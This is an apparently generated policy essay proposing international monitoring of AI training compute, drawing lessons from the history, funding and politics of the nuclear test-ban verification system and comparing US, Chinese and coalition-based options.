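Scientists exchanged test-ban data for years before there was a treaty, and the organisation in Vienna has operated for almost 30 years without the treaty coming into force. An AI monitoring system could also start informally, but this would be harder because companies own most of the data and the United States and China disagree about whether an international body should be involved.

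### Rehearsing for a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could monitor a test ban. The group met once or twice a year for two decades. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, by North and Stead, reports that more than 50 countries took part and had to agree unanimously on every report, procedure and data format. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran among the contributors.

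The group ran three trials:

- In 1984, countries exchanged short readings, such as the arrival times of seismic waves, over the telex network that weather services used.
- In the early 1990s they spent six weeks exchanging pieces of the recordings as well, partly by email. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, each processed them. The four sets of results were so hard to reconcile that the group concluded a single centre would be better.
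- From January 1995 a prototype centre in Arlington received continuous data from more than 50 stations and issued a daily bulletin of events, at first within 48 hours.

The prototype ran for five years and listed 99,212 events. Its software relied heavily on human analysts. They rejected about half of the events it flagged and added the ones it missed, which made up about a tenth of the final bulletin.

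A government could take part in this work without wanting a treaty. The Reagan administration decided in 1982 not to resume test-ban talks, but American scientists still joined the 1984 trial. But politics limited what the scientists could try, because governments objected to exchanging continuous recordings in real time until the Cold War was ending.

The states that had signed the treaty created the Preparatory Commission by a simple resolution in November 1996, so they did not have to wait for ratifications. In a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the scientists had already recommended that the third trial continue until the commission could take over the work and its funding. The Vienna centre took over both on 20 February 2000.

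### Thirty years of preparation

The commission's secretariat opened in March 1997 with nine people. An early CTBTO document shows that the first budget gave $8.21 million to the monitoring network and $4.35 million to the data centre, and that the commission planned to build on existing stations. The commission had 80 stations by 2005.

Governments expected the preparations to take three years, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

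Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations. China is also still adding to the network, and the CTBTO certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025. This arrangement suits a government that is unsure about the treaty, because the government receives the data and has a say in how the system develops, but nobody can yet demand to inspect its territory.

Provisional operation also causes problems. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement with the commission on matters such as maintenance and customs duties, and 42 of these agreements are in force. Much of the equipment is old. Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO* reports that some signatories argue that, until the treaty enters into force, the network exists only for testing, so the commission should not maintain it fully. Others reply that neglect would cost more in the end and that the data are already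 valuable.

### Who pays for the test-ban system?

The commission's members share its budget of about $130 million a year according to the UN's scale of contributions, adjusted because a few UN members have not signed the treaty. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization uses almost the same scale, so the rates in its *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) approximate each country's share.

| Country | Rate | Approximate share of $130 million |
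|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $28.6 million |
| China | 20.0% | $26.0 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $9.0 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $7.4 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | $5.2 million |
| France | 3.9% | $5.0 million |
| All others | 37.5% | $48.8 million |

The whole budget is small by the standards of the AI industry, at less than the roughly $140 million that Developer B's training run would cost in the earlier example.

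States do not always pay their dues. In May 2007 the United States lost its vote in the commission because it owed $38 million, The Washington Times (2007) reported. This was a mild penalty, because the commission tries to decide everything by consensus. The organisation warned that it could not complete the network without the money and that other countries might stop paying too. The network still grew, and the commission collected more than 90 per cent of its dues in both 2022 and 2023.

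Money is tight again, and the commission's budget for 2026 and 2027 has no increase for inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the same sum will buy about 6 per cent less by the end of the two years. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, recommends that the United States attach goals and performance measures to its support. It argues that Americans pay twice, through their dues and through the Defense Department, which maintains the American stations.

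The same complaint could easily arise over AI. If American companies had to buy meters for their own data centres while the US government paid the largest share of the international budget, Congress would probably question the arrangement.

### Does AI have anything similar?

The test-ban scientists had several advantages. Seismologists were already recording earthquakes, mostly at public expense, and had good reasons to compare their results. The prototype centre's bulletins soon improved the main American and international earthquake catalogues, so the work was useful even if the treaty talks failed. The recordings also revealed few secrets.

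Timing also helped the test-ban treaty. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, and France and China followed in 1996. In signing the treaty, the five main nuclear powers were promising not to restart something they had already stopped. AI developers, by contrast, are still competing, and monitoring would show who was ahead.

AI has some of what such a system would need to start without a treaty. Grid operators need to measure the rapid swings in power demand from large data centres for their own purposes, much as seismologists needed to record earthquakes. Companies and governments can use incident reports to defend their own computers. The network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests, although China is not a member and the tests have not covered compute monitoring. The UN's scientific panel has experts from all regions, but it writes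 reports and does not run experiments.

The system still needs a group of technical experts, including Americans and Chinese, with a mandate to try out the exchange of monitoring data. The group could begin with a test as modest as the 1984 telex trial. Half a dozen publicly owned computing clusters in different countries could send hourly readings of power and chip use to two analysis centres for six weeks. The organisers could secretly schedule a large training run at one cluster and switch off the meters at another, then see whether the two centres noticed and whether they agreed.

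Such a trial would need no treaty and very little money. It could show whether experts from rival countries interpret the same readings the same way, but not whether the methods work against a government that is trying to cheat. It would also have to happen quickly. The test-ban group took eight years to reach its first trial, and ChatGPT has existed for only half that long.

### What Washington and Beijing want

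The United States has rejected a global authority for AI several times. In September 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi.

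At the Council's 23 September 2026 meeting, Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also argued that worries about losing control of AI did not justify pausing its development or constraining it with a new global structure, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

These statements are about control, and a body that only passed on data would control nothing. The Trump administration does not object to every exchange of information, since it has agreed to exchange incident alerts with China. It also sent an official to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. But Kratsios's word "drift" suggests that he worries about what a modest body might become. A promise that the body would never issue verdicts might not reassure him unless the founding text made the promise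 hard to change.

At the same meeting, by contrast, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides, apparently referring to American-led groups.

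In a part of his speech that comes close to the subject of monitoring, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation between countries to deal with AI's risks. But Xinhua's account includes no offer to share data on compute or training runs, and no support for verification. On 31 July Fu had promised to consult other countries through the UN on the future of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he again called for unity and cooperation when he returned to the subject in the Security Council on 24 November.

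China has risked little so far by supporting a UN body, because the United States is likely to block one. A specific request would better test China's willingness to take part, such as asking it to send the chip counts for one public computing centre to a shared database. If China agreed, other governments would learn that it was willing to supply data as well as discuss principles.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Many other governments want to act. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would use its 2027 G20 presidency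 to seek a single set of global safety standards.

### The people who build the models

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which would supply the system's data, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said no company or country wants to slow down alone, but the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools."

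The signatories include Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They are senior enough to order their companies to start sharing data. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested in his comment that laboratories start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

However, the statement does not commit any company to install a meter or publish a figure. It calls for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown, and does not specify the tools. Amodei was more specific in September, when he told the Security Council that states need systems to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua.

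The statement also asks for help from the US government, which has since said it does not want AI constrained by a global structure. The White House could support research on the tools without agreeing to use them, as the Reagan administration did with test-ban monitoring. The companies could still start without its permission by making the public compute disclosures described earlier, which any government could read.

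### What could Australia do?

The Lowy Institute article that proposed trials of power monitoring also argues that a country with its own frontier developers is a poor choice to verify an agreement, because it might favour them or use inspections to learn rivals' methods. It adds that Australia has no developer to favour and no advanced project that could use stolen secrets.

In 1996, India blocked the test-ban treaty at the Geneva talks, which required consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This rescued the treaty but did not win over India, whose ratification is still needed for it to enter into force. For AI, a similar move could create an institution without the United States, but it could not make American companies send it data.

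The article acknowledges that China is unlikely to see Australia as neutral, because Australia is a US ally. It therefore presents Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body, not as the sole judge. That seems right. Both sides would find it easier to trust a trial that Australia ran jointly with a country closer to China.

Australia already has most of the people and buildings it would need. One government office handles nuclear and chemical verification, and a new AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, but nothing connects the two. The article recommends that they jointly plan a research programme open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, so engineers could design monitoring equipment into some of the new ones instead of adding it later.

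### Three ways to begin

The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing simultaneously through a narrow deal between the United States and China, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN. A shared data system could start in any of the three.

**The United States and China could start by exchanging data, and others could join later.** The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, so the exchange could cover roughly 90 per cent of it from the start. Each country would pay for its own staff, and the cost would be small. But both would first have to collect the data, since neither has a law that requires companies to report large training runs.

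Other countries would get nothing until the two powers let them in. They might wait a long time, because each new country with access makes a leak more likely and both founders would have to approve it. The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing at the outset to send everyone a few kinds of information, such as short incident notices. If either founder left, the exchange would end. Russia's suspension of the New START treaty in 2023 shows how quickly that can happen.

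The EU would probably be the most useful member of a coalition of willing states. Under the AI Act, American developers that sell large models in Europe must notify the European Commission, regardless of the US government's views on global governance. A confidentiality agreement with the Commission could let the other members learn about some American training runs even if the United States stayed out. Members could also contribute incident reports, records of chip imports and readings from their own public clusters.

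The members would pay, perhaps in shares based on the UN's scale of assessments. A state without AI developers could join early, receive warnings about attacks and get training for its analysts. If the EU left, the coalition would lose its legal route to the American companies. A developer could also keep a model outside the EU's rules by not selling it there. The coalition would have little information about China.

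Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and other technology, may also produce some relevant data. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. It plans a digital platform to speed up shipments of semiconductors and AI equipment by recording where they come from, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. If the pilot works, the records could also help track chips. But the United States designed the platform to make trade easier for its partners, and China would have good reason to call the initiative a small circle.

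Countries without AI developers would gain the most from a universal UN body, because they would have equal access from the first day and a say in what the body did. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN body would need to offer training and equipment, as the test-ban organisation does, to keep governments' support.

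The system's weakness is its dependence on the United States. If a UN body collected data on all 500 supercomputers and the United States then left, the body would lose three-quarters of the computing power it covered and 22 per cent of its budget. The other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to cover the shortfall. China would then account for about 60 per cent of the remaining computing power and 26 per cent of the budget. Some of America's allies might also leave.

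An American departure would do much less damage to the test-ban network. The United States hosts a little over a tenth of the network's facilities, and stations in other countries could still detect a large explosion in Nevada. Even if the United States stays in a UN body, it might not pay its dues. By 31 August 2026, the US government had paid none of its 2026 dues to the FAO.

| | US–China exchange | Coalition of the willing | Universal UN body |
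|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data? | The two governments, from their own developers | EU notices, members' incident reports, import records and public clusters | All states, but mostly the United States and China |
| Who pays? | Each side pays its own costs | Members | All members, on the UN scale |
| What do states without AI developers gain? | Nothing at first | Warnings and training, if they join | Equal access, a vote and training |
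| What if the largest supplier leaves? | The exchange ends | It loses its legal access to American companies' notices, if the EU leaves | It loses most of its data and over a fifth of its budget |

A fourth possibility is that China's World AI Cooperation Organization develops its own data system alongside a Western one. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization in Shanghai, and Fu described it as open to more members. In the trial of the early 1990s, four centres had trouble reconciling their results even when they worked from the same recordings. Two AI centres with different members, definitions and data would find this much harder.

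Starting with a coalition is probably best, because it does not need both the US and Chinese governments to agree. The coalition should invite American and Chinese scientists to its technical trials even if their governments stay out, and publish its data formats so that the US–China channel could use them too. When governments opened formal negotiations on the test ban in January 1994, scientists had already been running trials for ten years. If a serious AI incident changed minds in either government, negotiators would be much better off with a tested system than with proposals alone.
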